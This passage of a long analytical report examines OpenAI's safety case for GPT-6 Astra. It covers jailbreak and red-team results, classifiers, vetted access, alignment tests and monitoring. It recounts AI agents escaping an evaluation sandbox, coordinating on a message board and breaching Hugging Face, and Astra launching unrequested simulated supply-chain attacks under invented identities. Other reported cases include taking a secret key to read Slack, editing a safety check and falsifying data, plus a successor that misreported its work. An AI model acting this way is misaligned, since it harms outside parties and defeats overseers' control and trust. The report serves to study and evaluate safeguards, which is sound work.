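The figure is also a poor guide to how often a determined person would succeed. As with o3-mini, an attacker can try repeatedly, and ten independent attempts at 8.5% each would give a 59% chance of at least one success. But OpenAI tested the model alone, without the product's classifiers and account checks, which might have stopped most of the attacks that got past Astra's training. The success rate against the product could therefore be higher or lower than 8.5%, depending on the attacker and the other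 safeguards.

A model can also score well by refusing too much. GPT-6 Luna, a faster and cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September, refused 87.5% of the same cyber prompts, but OpenAI warns that some of Luna's high scores may come from a tendency to refuse legitimate requests. OpenAI reports that Astra made fewer unnecessary refusals than Sol in general safety tests, so over-refusal is probably not the main reason for Astra's score.

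The result does show that OpenAI's new training made Astra much harder to fool with the kinds of attack that had worked on earlier models. OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that read its answers and changed their approach over a long conversation. A model passes this test only if it withstands every attempt within a given budget, and Astra again did better than its predecessors. This test is better evidence than the more famous percentage because its attackers behave more like real ones and OpenAI had kept them out of training too.

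### Classifiers and risky accounts

If Astra doesn't refuse, OpenAI's classifiers can still block the answer. They work in the same two stages as ChatGPT agent's monitors, but cover cybersecurity as well as biology. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors patterns in Astra's internal activity as it writes. If these patterns suggest a harmful answer is coming, the system stops sending text to the user until a separate check finishes.

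These classifiers enforce stricter rules than Astra's own training does. For example, they block ordinary users from searching for flaws on a large scale or combining several flaws into one attack, even though security researchers do both for good reasons. But the classifiers don't seem to have become much more accurate. OpenAI reports that its reasoning monitor performs about as well as the one for GPT-5.5, an earlier and less capable model. Most of the improvement in Astra's protection against misuse appears to come from its training.

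OpenAI also trained Astra to follow a second, more cautious set of limits, which the company can switch on for accounts it considers risky. Under these limits, Astra refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defence. OpenAI also gives its monitors more context for high-risk users, because an attacker can divide an attack into steps that each look harmless and spread them over several conversations. Both measures require OpenAI to identify the risky user first, and a careful attacker could open a new account for each step. Companies that build products on Astra can attach an identifier to each of their users, which helps OpenAI find the person responsible, but OpenAI describes this as optional.

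OpenAI tested the model and its safeguards together by automatically searching for jailbreaks. One part of this search used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Previously reported cyber jailbreaks no longer produced working attacks on ExploitBench, but new ones got Astra to help develop attacks. OpenAI added protections against the new jailbreaks and was still testing those protections when it published the system card.

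Four private red-teaming companies also tried to break the safeguards, and OpenAI told them which layer had blocked each attempt. To count, a jailbreak had to unlock things that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then measured how much of the model's ability it left intact. None of the companies found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. This is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't report how long they spent. It also doesn't report any test of Astra's misuse safeguards by a government institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which found the most serious problems with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI considers it likely that any model of this kind has some universal jailbreaks.

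### Who gets the advanced functions

OpenAI reserves most of Astra's offensive abilities for people it has vetted, under a program called Daybreak. The program started with a small group of testers, and OpenAI planned to add more security professionals later through an access level called Daybreak Blue. Organizations can apply for their teams, and individuals must prove their identity and turn on stronger account protection.

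Astra will do much more security work with Daybreak Blue than with ordinary access. Experts who find a security flaw often write a sample attack to prove it is real. Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks that asked for such an attack with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For authorized test attacks on a company's own systems, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. In a separate test of advanced and largely unrestricted cyber work, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests, even with Daybreak Blue.

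The low figures for ordinary access are good evidence that someone who openly asks Astra for an attack will not get one. They don't cover people who disguise their requests, so they complement the jailbreak tests. The 92% figure would apply to an attacker who stole a vetted user's account or deceived OpenAI about who they are. OpenAI lists stolen accounts as a threat and continues to monitor vetted users, but it doesn't estimate how often its checks let the wrong person through.

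OpenAI couldn't argue that it trusted the users of ChatGPT agent. For Astra, it can make that argument about the users of the most dangerous functions, and use refusals and classifiers for everyone else. This is better than one set of rules for everyone, because cybersecurity defenders and attackers have such similar needs that a filter can't easily tell them apart. But the arrangement becomes weaker with every group that OpenAI admits, and OpenAI intends to admit many more.

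Someone who stole Astra's weights could avoid all of these restrictions. The system card mentions encryption, limits on outgoing data and programs to detect disloyal insiders, but its security section is only two paragraphs long and doesn't name the attackers these measures are meant to stop. This is a serious gap in the public case for releasing a model that can attack hardened systems, since foreign intelligence services would have an obvious use for it.

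### Whether Astra stays within its task

For the second route, OpenAI relies mainly on Astra's alignment, meaning its tendency to stay within what the user has authorized. It compared Astra with Sol in situations where breaking a rule would help the model finish its work. OpenAI ran the first three tests in the table at the highest reasoning effort and without the product's other safeguards.

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
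|---|---|---|---|
| Denied command | Retrying a command that a second AI model has blocked, or getting around the block | 5% | 0% |
| Workplace warnings | Looking for a way past an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Honeypot | Attacking a planted system outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Office and browser tasks, with the usual instructions about asking for approval | Unauthorized purchases, leaked data and similar results | 8.0% | 3.0% |
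| Replay of 54,218 coding tasks by OpenAI staff | Actions that a user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI designed the honeypot test after the July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. It took the hardest problems from that evaluation and placed a second, easier target in the surrounding software. A model could get the answer by attacking this target, which was outside its task. Astra never tried to attack it, and solved 1.3% of the problems honestly and failed the rest. OpenAI had penalized cheating in other tasks but had not trained Astra on tests like this one, so the result is some evidence that the training against cheating generalized.

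The test closest to ordinary work is the replay of coding tasks. OpenAI took real conversations between its staff and its coding tool, and had each model continue from the same point while another model imitated the computer's responses. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations as serious, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one, a user asked about duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, Astra changed a safety check so that it could deploy unreviewed code. At this rate, a million similar tasks would produce more than 600 serious flags. OpenAI cautions that outside use may differ from its own.

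Astra often recognizes tests, which makes all of these results harder to interpret. Its reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In the tasks where neither model mentioned this possibility, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is reassuring, but a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had the same difficulty. In one of its simulations, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it used, and Apollo had only three days for testing. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

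Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to emphasize that a test without failures doesn't establish that Astra will respect every restriction outside that test. A more basic problem is that most of these results compare Astra with Sol, so they show that Astra is probably better behaved than a model with serious problems. But the framework's standard is whether the remaining risk is sufficiently small, and a more capable model can do more damage each time it misbehaves.

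### The UK AI Security Institute's result

The UK AI Security Institute tested for a similar tendency and got a more worrying result. OpenAI reports that in 60 of the institute's 499 runs (12%), Astra carried out simulated attacks that nobody had requested, including supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker inserts malicious code into software that other people use.

The institute put Astra in a simulation of a difficult hacking test. Earlier attempts had failed, and Astra appeared to have internet access that someone had left on by accident. It could try to reach its goal by attacking an unrelated open-source project. Astra sometimes invented identities and first contributed useful code to gain the developers' trust. Other AI models simulated every website and response, so no real systems were at risk.

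This test and OpenAI's honeypot test both gave Astra difficult hacking problems, but they offered different opportunities to misbehave. In OpenAI's test, the forbidden target was a planted service close to the assigned one, and attacking it resembled the cheating OpenAI had penalized in training. In the institute's test, Astra had what looked like open internet access and could choose its own targets, and the attack took many steps that each looked fairly ordinary. Astra may have learned to avoid the kind of shortcut in OpenAI's test without learning a general rule to stay within its task.

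The instructions in those 499 runs did not say whether Astra could use the internet. When the institute ruled out internet use more explicitly, Astra showed this behaviour in only 2 of 500 runs. The drop fits OpenAI's finding that Astra usually respects explicit restrictions. But users won't think of every restriction in advance, and an agent with Astra's abilities should not attack strangers even when nobody has told it not to.

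In 81% of cases, Astra tried to ask for permission before taking certain steps. In 27% it went ahead after only automated replies, and sometimes its reasoning identified them as automated. Astra also often considered that the environment might be a simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated, the result is much less worrying. The institute was still investigating this, and it noted that other companies' models had attacked real systems after wrongly deciding they were simulated.

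The institute chose a situation likely to cause trouble, and most customers will never give Astra a hacking test, so the 12% is not an estimate of how often the released product attacks anyone. The result is more relevant to vetted users, who are more likely to give Astra difficult hacking problems and for whom OpenAI relaxes some restrictions. The result also makes the zero in OpenAI's honeypot test much weaker evidence about Astra's behaviour in general.

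### Monitoring the model's actions

OpenAI's second protection against unauthorized action is a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and checks its actions. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it applies this monitoring whenever Astra uses tools for an outside customer, and that this takes significant computing power. Constantin puts the overhead of the new monitoring that OpenAI described in August at about 20%. The monitor looks for signs that Astra is going beyond its instructions, for example by moving sensitive data or deleting files without permission. If it detects a serious problem, it can pause or end the task. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review what happened and let Astra continue.

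The monitor works alongside Astra and does not approve each action in advance. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra may do damage before the monitor responds, and that the monitor may miss harmful behaviour altogether. Protection also varies with how customers connect to the model. When customers send each request separately, without an identifier linking it to previous ones, the monitor can check the requests and send an alert, but it can't link them into one task or pause the conversation automatically. OpenAI doesn't apply the monitor to one older interface, where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time.

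Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol was. OpenAI says good alignment is the main protection and that monitoring can't replace it. This is probably the right priority for a product with so many users, but it means the finding for this route depends mostly on the alignment tests. The institute's result is the strongest reason to doubt those tests.

Since the launch, OpenAI has also extended Astra's uses to "dots", always-on agents covered in an appendix added to the system card on 29 September. An agent that works continuously has more chances to exceed its instructions while nobody is watching, so OpenAI's finding for this product has to rely even more on alignment and monitoring.

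### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to launch Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explains that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for how it reported its work to users. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

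Jain's explanation concerns the model's own conduct and doesn't mention malicious users or a new capability threshold. So a model can fail even if it is no more dangerous in an attacker's hands. Jain also said that a model that stops at every obstacle is safe but lazy, while one that keeps going may ignore limits the user cares about. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so the same training that made it more useful may have made it less likely to stop.

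The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's review can lead to a refusal. The company gave up a planned product the day before its developer conference, where a new model would have attracted a lot of attention. The refusal is also a reason to take the earlier approval of Astra more seriously, because outsiders learn nothing from an approval if every model is approved.

But OpenAI has not said where the bar is. GPT-6 Astra passed even though it looked for ways around workplace restrictions in 19% of tests. Jain gave no corresponding figure for GPT-6.1 Astra, so readers can't tell how much worse the newer model was, or whether OpenAI had become stricter after the summer's incidents. According to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, OpenAI also did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside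 the company too, but has an "extremely high bar" for those it ships to users.

News reports described the model as shelved or scrapped. In November, OpenAI cited it as an example of holding a model back when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards, which does not rule out a later release.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not decide whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The argument applies at least as much to the release of Astra, where a mistake could have harmed people who had no say in the decision. In both cases, OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and decided whether the model had met it.

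## Training and testing outside the release rating

When OpenAI approved Astra for release, it judged the model with classifiers, account checks and monitoring in place. Researchers inside a company often work with the same model, or an unreleased one, without those protections. To measure a model's risk before safeguards, they have to switch off the refusals and filters that its rating after safeguards depends on. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during such a test.

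### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a run of ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to attack a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no known solution. OpenAI intended each agent (a copy of a model working on one task) to work alone and without internet access. But some agents left their test environment, shared their discoveries on an improvised message board, and looked for answers on other companies' systems. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

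Most of the attack came from Internal Model 1, an OpenAI research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI never intended to release it, so no release rating would have covered it. Some Sol agents also took part and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and the credentials for its messaging platform. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. The damage was far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but some of it fell on Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

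Standing instructions, safety classifiers and a second model that reviews risky actions make misbehaviour less likely in OpenAI's products, but none of these applied in the test. OpenAI was monitoring the written reasoning of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained this by saying the company had underestimated what the model could do. The only remaining safeguard was the isolation of the test environment, which the agents defeated by exploiting previously unknown flaws.

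OpenAI had a good reason to leave out some of these safeguards, because a classifier that blocks attacks would have interfered with a test of how well the models can attack. But OpenAI could have kept running monitoring that only alerts staff, since it would not have changed the scores until someone stepped in.

OpenAI also had warnings. An internal team saw agents reaching the internet in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The leaders who dealt with it did not know how significant the message board was, and testing resumed after repairs. OpenAI did not link its agents to the breach until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it publicly.

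### Whether production safeguards would have prevented it

OpenAI believes that "our production safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident", according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company bases this on tests it ran afterwards.

In one, it measured how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. But an evaluation involves many runs, so an attack could still occur. For example, if the rate fell from one run in ten to one in a thousand, 1,000 independent runs would have a 63% chance of producing at least one attack. In July, a single success could spread because the agents shared their methods.

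OpenAI also had its action reviewer check a sample of the agents' actions, and the reviewer flagged many of the dangerous ones. In a third test, the company found that its monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But this test used the monitoring in place in August, which OpenAI had improved with what it learned from the incident, so the result is weak evidence about the safeguards it had in July.

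Outsiders have checked parts of OpenAI's account, but OpenAI cites no outside test of this claim. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI confirm what had happened. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, independently investigated why the models had behaved as they did. Testing the claim would mean repeating the evaluation with the July safeguards on, preferably with an outsider choosing the conditions. The claim is plausible but rests on OpenAI's word. Even if the claim is right, those safeguards were not running where the breach began.

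### Breaches in other companies' tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations, Axios reports. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates Anthropic's announcement to 30 July and traces the breaches to misconfigured evaluations going back to April. The models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. Disclosures of this kind led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating in August.

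In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked a third party's system. Meta attributed this to an independent testing company that had misconfigured the model's internet access (*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). Outside testing makes a release rating more credible, but each tester needs an environment that can contain the model. A developer that checks only its own systems can miss a weaker one at an outside tester.

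### Which rules already covered internal work

OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires only security controls while a model rated High is in development. For models rated Critical, it requires safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans". Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so the stricter rule did not apply to Internal Model 1.

OpenAI's separate policy for Californian and European law, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, covers the models the company releases. It covers internal models only in some cases, when the risk is that a model will get around human oversight. The July incident seems to fit that exception, yet two months after adopting the policy, OpenAI was still running the evaluation without monitoring. The Next Web adds that Europe's rules on reporting incidents may not apply to Internal Model 1, although that model did most of the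 work.

Google exempts internal use from its deployment requirements for misuse, and it requires safeguards against misalignment only for high-risk internal uses. Before July, few people would probably have counted a set of hacking puzzles in a closed environment as high-risk. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover sabotage by models inside the company, but its new policy doesn't make acceptable risk a condition for all internal work.

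### OpenAI's pauses and new requirements

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from working on research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided job by job what could restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a further two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models that the company planned to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and gets rewards for succeeding. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.

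OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for jobs that run untrusted code, and networks designed so that one breach doesn't give a model internet access. For any model at least as capable as Sol, it also requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools. It monitors all use of Astra with tools. These rules apply whether or not OpenAI intends to release a model, so they would probably have covered Internal Model 1.

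But someone still has to judge whether a model is as capable as Sol. OpenAI left Internal Model 1 unmonitored because it had underestimated the model, and it could make the same mistake when applying the new rule. Monitoring every model that uses tools would avoid this but take more computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between jobs.

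OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the alert is severe, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the job. In November, the company introduced Control Room, a system that cuts off a job's access to the model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the cutoff takes at most 35 seconds and that Control Room blocks all requests if it fails.

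The 35 seconds start when someone orders a stop, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. If every step takes the full time allowed, a dangerous job could continue for about an hour after the monitors first detect it. That would have been fast enough in the July incident. When OpenAI replayed the incident with its newer monitoring, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A more capable model might carry out such a breach in far less time.

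A real incident on 20 September tested the new arrangements better than the replay, because OpenAI couldn't have adjusted its monitors for it in advance. A model in training exploited a configuration error and got limited internet access. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The monitoring worked well, but the isolation had failed again, a month after OpenAI announced stricter requirements for it.

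OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the company later said the halt had hurt its competitive position. The halt was a stronger response than the one in early July, when testing resumed within days of the outage, and it also affected models and tests that had played no part in the incident.

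### Safety cases before training

Until 2026, developers mostly wrote safety cases to justify releasing a model. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argues that it should also need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of misaligned behaviour. The safety argument would then be made before the risk arises, since a model can acquire new abilities and undesirable behaviour during the run.

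OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. Six weeks later, it required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. OpenAI probably didn't solve the problem of rigour in that time, so an "approved safety case" may be less rigorous than the term suggests. Even so, staff would have to write down why they think a job is safe before they start it.

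### How the protections change from research to release

On 18 November, OpenAI set out which protections it relies on at each stage of a model's life.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Closed environments without live internet access | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The wider internet, staff messages, code and internal systems | Alignment, system-level controls and real-time monitoring |
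| External deployment | Whatever customers connect to it | Alignment and system-level controls, with monitoring in most settings |

During research, OpenAI doesn't yet know how well a model will behave, so it limits what the model can reach. It also has teams of its strongest models try to get around these limits, to find weaknesses before a model in training does. Employees can't do much practical work with a model that has no access to their files and tools, so once they start using it, OpenAI has to depend more on the model's own conduct and on controls over what it may do.

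The hardest decision is therefore when to allow a model to be used outside research. OpenAI requires a safety review before each move to the next stage, but says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions. OpenAI also required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. Such an evaluation has to predict how a model will behave with access it has never had.

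OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December, gives some evidence on how well this works. The models it studied, which often reason about how a test will judge them, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One would expect the opposite from a model that behaves well only when watched. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. The tests therefore seem useful for ranking models, but OpenAI can't tell from a ranking whether the best model is safe enough to access its internal systems. During training, OpenAI also tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour and uses this to help decide whether to continue a run.

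### Outside checks on internal work

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations to examine its models during training and internal use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests.

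METR's and Apollo's work could provide the independent evidence on monitoring that has been missing since July. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to carry out checks, including whether training rewarded models for undermining safeguards. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than employees, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that they would have the same.

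California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, describing the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". These are allegations, and the number doesn't show how serious the other incidents were. But a court could order OpenAI to hand over internal records that the assessors may not be free to publish.

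## Deployment rules and security rules compared

In most of the eight cases, the developer published far more about how well its deployment safeguards work than about how well it protects the model's weights. Yet theft of the weights is the failure it is least able to reverse. The table compares the deployment rules with the security rules.

| Case | Deployment rules: threat and timing | Security rules: threat and timing | How the developer tested them | Who could set them aside | What the developer could undo |
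|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 scorecard | Misuse and harmful autonomy; no release above Medium after safeguards | Theft; from High before safeguards, or a forecast of it | Capability tests with and without safeguards; no public grade for security | Leadership, unless the board reversed it | A release, but not a theft |
| ChatGPT agent | Biological misuse; at High, before external release | Theft; at High, during development | Red-teaming, monitor tests and a study of novices; no published audit | Leadership, with board oversight | A jailbreak or a release, but not a theft |
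| Claude Opus 4 | Weapons misuse; at release, once Anthropic couldn't rule out CBRN-3 | Theft by most non-state attackers; same trigger, including during training | Long red-teaming programs; outside security reviews without published results | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A jailbreak or a release, but not a theft |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | Weapons misuse from CB-1; sabotage through monitoring and reports | Theft from CB-1; much stronger security only recommended at CB-2 | Classifier tests and Risk Reports, which METR partly reviewed | Anthropic, sometimes with approval from its board and Trust | Missing safeguards, once it notices the gap |
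| Google and Gemini 4 Argon | Misuse before external release; misalignment also before high-risk internal use | Theft, tampering and self-copying; from further development onwards | Jailbreak tests and outside testers; penetration tests of Google's infrastructure | Google's internal governance bodies | A hosted release, but not a theft or an open release |
| gpt-oss | None that users can't remove; the model had to stay below High after hostile retraining | None once the weights are public | Hostile retraining, with outside review of the method | Nobody had to, because the model stayed below High | Nothing |
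| GPT-6 Astra | Cyber misuse and unauthorized attacks; at Critical, from development onwards | Theft; at Critical, before development can continue | Jailbreak searches and tests of the model's conduct; no published security results | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Access and running tasks, but not a completed attack |
| OpenAI's internal testing since August 2026 | Unauthorized action; monitoring for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Theft and escape; stronger isolation for jobs that run untrusted code | Replays of the July incident, and models that try to escape | OpenAI, which approves its own safety cases | A running job, but not damage to other companies |

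The same capability threshold usually triggers both deployment and security rules, but security rules mostly start during training, while rules against misuse start only when outsiders can use the model. In between, employees may use a dangerous model or run automated tests on it with little protection beyond the security of its weights.

OpenAI's 2025 framework partly covers this period. It requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment of any model that reaches High for cybersecurity. AI Lab Watch interprets the framework as imposing such a requirement only for cybersecurity, although OpenAI also suggests a report on misalignment for any High model that can carry out a long attack unaided. The requirement may not have covered the July evaluation, because it isn't clear that a test counts as a deployment.

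In every case, the people who can set a rule aside also decide whether the company has met it, so they may never need a formal waiver. Google also lets itself skip the full capability assessment for a small release, such as to a few trusted testers, if its governance body would accept the risk even if the model had reached a threshold. This is a reasonable way to save time, but Google might then share a model without knowing how dangerous it is.

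Developers have good reason to keep their security details secret, but an outside auditor could attack the defences in private and publish which kinds of attacker the defences stopped.

### Controls behind a favourable rating

Apart from gpt-oss and the models that OpenAI rated below High, every favourable rating depended on roughly the same controls.

| Control | What has to remain true | What should lead to a new rating |
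|---|---|---|
| Working classifiers | They run wherever people can reach the model | An outage, a route around them, or a large fall in detection |
| Staffed review | Trained people read alerts soon enough to act | A growing backlog or slower responses |
| Patching | The developer fixes jailbreaks before attackers get much use from them | A universal jailbreak that stays open longer than expected |
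| Account identity | Banned users can't easily return, and vetted users are who they claim to be | Stolen keys, fake accounts, or a large expansion of vetted access |
| Logs | Staff can reconstruct what users and models did | Missing records, or requests that staff can't link together |
| Access limits | Users, employees and the model have only the access that the rating covered | New tools, fine-tuning or internet access |
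| Unstolen weights | Nobody outside the company and its approved partners has a copy | A theft, a leak, or signs of a break-in |

Anthropic's classifiers were missing from its feedback platforms, and OpenAI's monitoring was missing from the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. Developers therefore need to check routinely that each control is switched on everywhere, and to test how well it works.

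OpenAI's rules for reopening a finding are in its Frontier Governance Framework, the policy it wrote for Californian and European law. For models under European law, OpenAI promises to update its report if it has reasonable grounds to think something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk. Its examples are further training that changes the model's abilities, new uses or integrations that raise the risk, and serious incidents. OpenAI also considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update.

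The developer doesn't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This avoids duplicate work, but customers may keep using the older model after the new one is released. The launch could also be delayed, as it was with GPT-6.1 Astra.

A better rule in the same policy has OpenAI write down the foreseeable conditions under which its justification might no longer hold. Staff will find it harder to explain away a problem if they have already agreed that it would matter. Publishing these conditions would let outsiders watch for them too. If an essential control fails, the developer should restrict the model immediately and work out the new rating afterwards, because attackers could exploit the failure during the review.

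### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose people make 1,000 malicious attempts a year to get dangerous help from a hosted model. The safeguards block 99% of them, so 10 get through. Monitoring stops 80% of those before they lead to harm, which leaves 2. There is also a 2% chance each year that someone steals the weights, and a theft would enable 200 harmful uses. On average, theft adds 0.02 × 200 = 4 harmful uses a year, bringing the total to 6.

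| Situation | Through the service | Through theft, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Half as many attempts pass the safeguards | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Half the chance of theft | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| No monitoring | 10 | 4 | 14 |

Here better security would reduce the total more than better classifiers would, but this depends on the guess about how many harmful uses a theft would enable. If a theft enabled only 50, it would add 1 a year and the starting total would be 3. Better classifiers would then reduce the total to 2, and better security would reduce it to 2.5.

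The average also doesn't show how much the years would differ. With these numbers, 98 years in 100 would have 2 harmful uses, and the 2 years with a theft would have 202. Over ten years, the chance of at least one theft is about 18%. A developer that worries mainly about the worst year should spend more on security than it would if it looked only at the average.

Losing the monitoring does the most damage, even though it handles only 10 attempts a year. The loss would also be easy to overlook, because ordinary users would notice no difference.

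### When one attacker beats both layers

The calculation multiplies the 1% of attempts that pass the safeguards by the 20% that monitoring misses. This is correct only if monitoring misses 20% of the attempts that have already passed the safeguards. Developers often test each layer separately, and a miss rate measured that way may not apply to those attempts.

Suppose the developer instead tested its monitoring on a sample drawn from all 1,000 attempts, most of them clumsy, and found that it caught 80%. It would miss 200 of the 1,000. If the same few skilled attackers can defeat both layers, those 200 could include all 10 attempts that pass the safeguards. All 10 would then succeed, and the yearly total would be 14, the same as with no monitoring. The monitoring could also catch all 10, so the two test results are consistent with anything from 0 to 10 successes. Multiplying the two failure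 rates gives 2 successes, but this assumes that the layers fail independently.

Failures don't always cluster in this way, since searching for a jailbreak can set off the monitors, as it did with ChatGPT agent. Assuming that the layers fail independently is most dangerous when the attackers are patient experts, who can study both layers before they try anything serious. The developer should therefore test its monitoring on attacks that have already beaten its other safeguards.

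The choice of attacks can also distort such a test. In November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's red team published a case study of how this choice can make evaluations of monitors misleading.

### What it takes to break the safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's latest comparison across companies is its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. By then, the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This weakens Anthropic's argument that a jailbroken model is much less useful to an attacker.

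In tests of biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart, an expert got past one system's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, while the other system took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. The institute expects a novice to need far longer. Even so, seven hours is little time for a skilled attacker prepared to work for months.

The progress was mostly limited to biology and to companies that had invested heavily in safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that jailbreaks in the institute's work took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

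In data from a public attack competition, more capable models weren't reliably harder to break. Differences in general capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance to attack, so a developer can't assume that a more capable model will be better protected.

Newer tests of single models fit this pattern. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the model's safeguards as OpenAI's strongest to date. The institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but The Decoder reports that the institute couldn't verify the final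 version. In February, the institute had announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so the number of hours experts need to break safeguards may become a less useful measure of protection.

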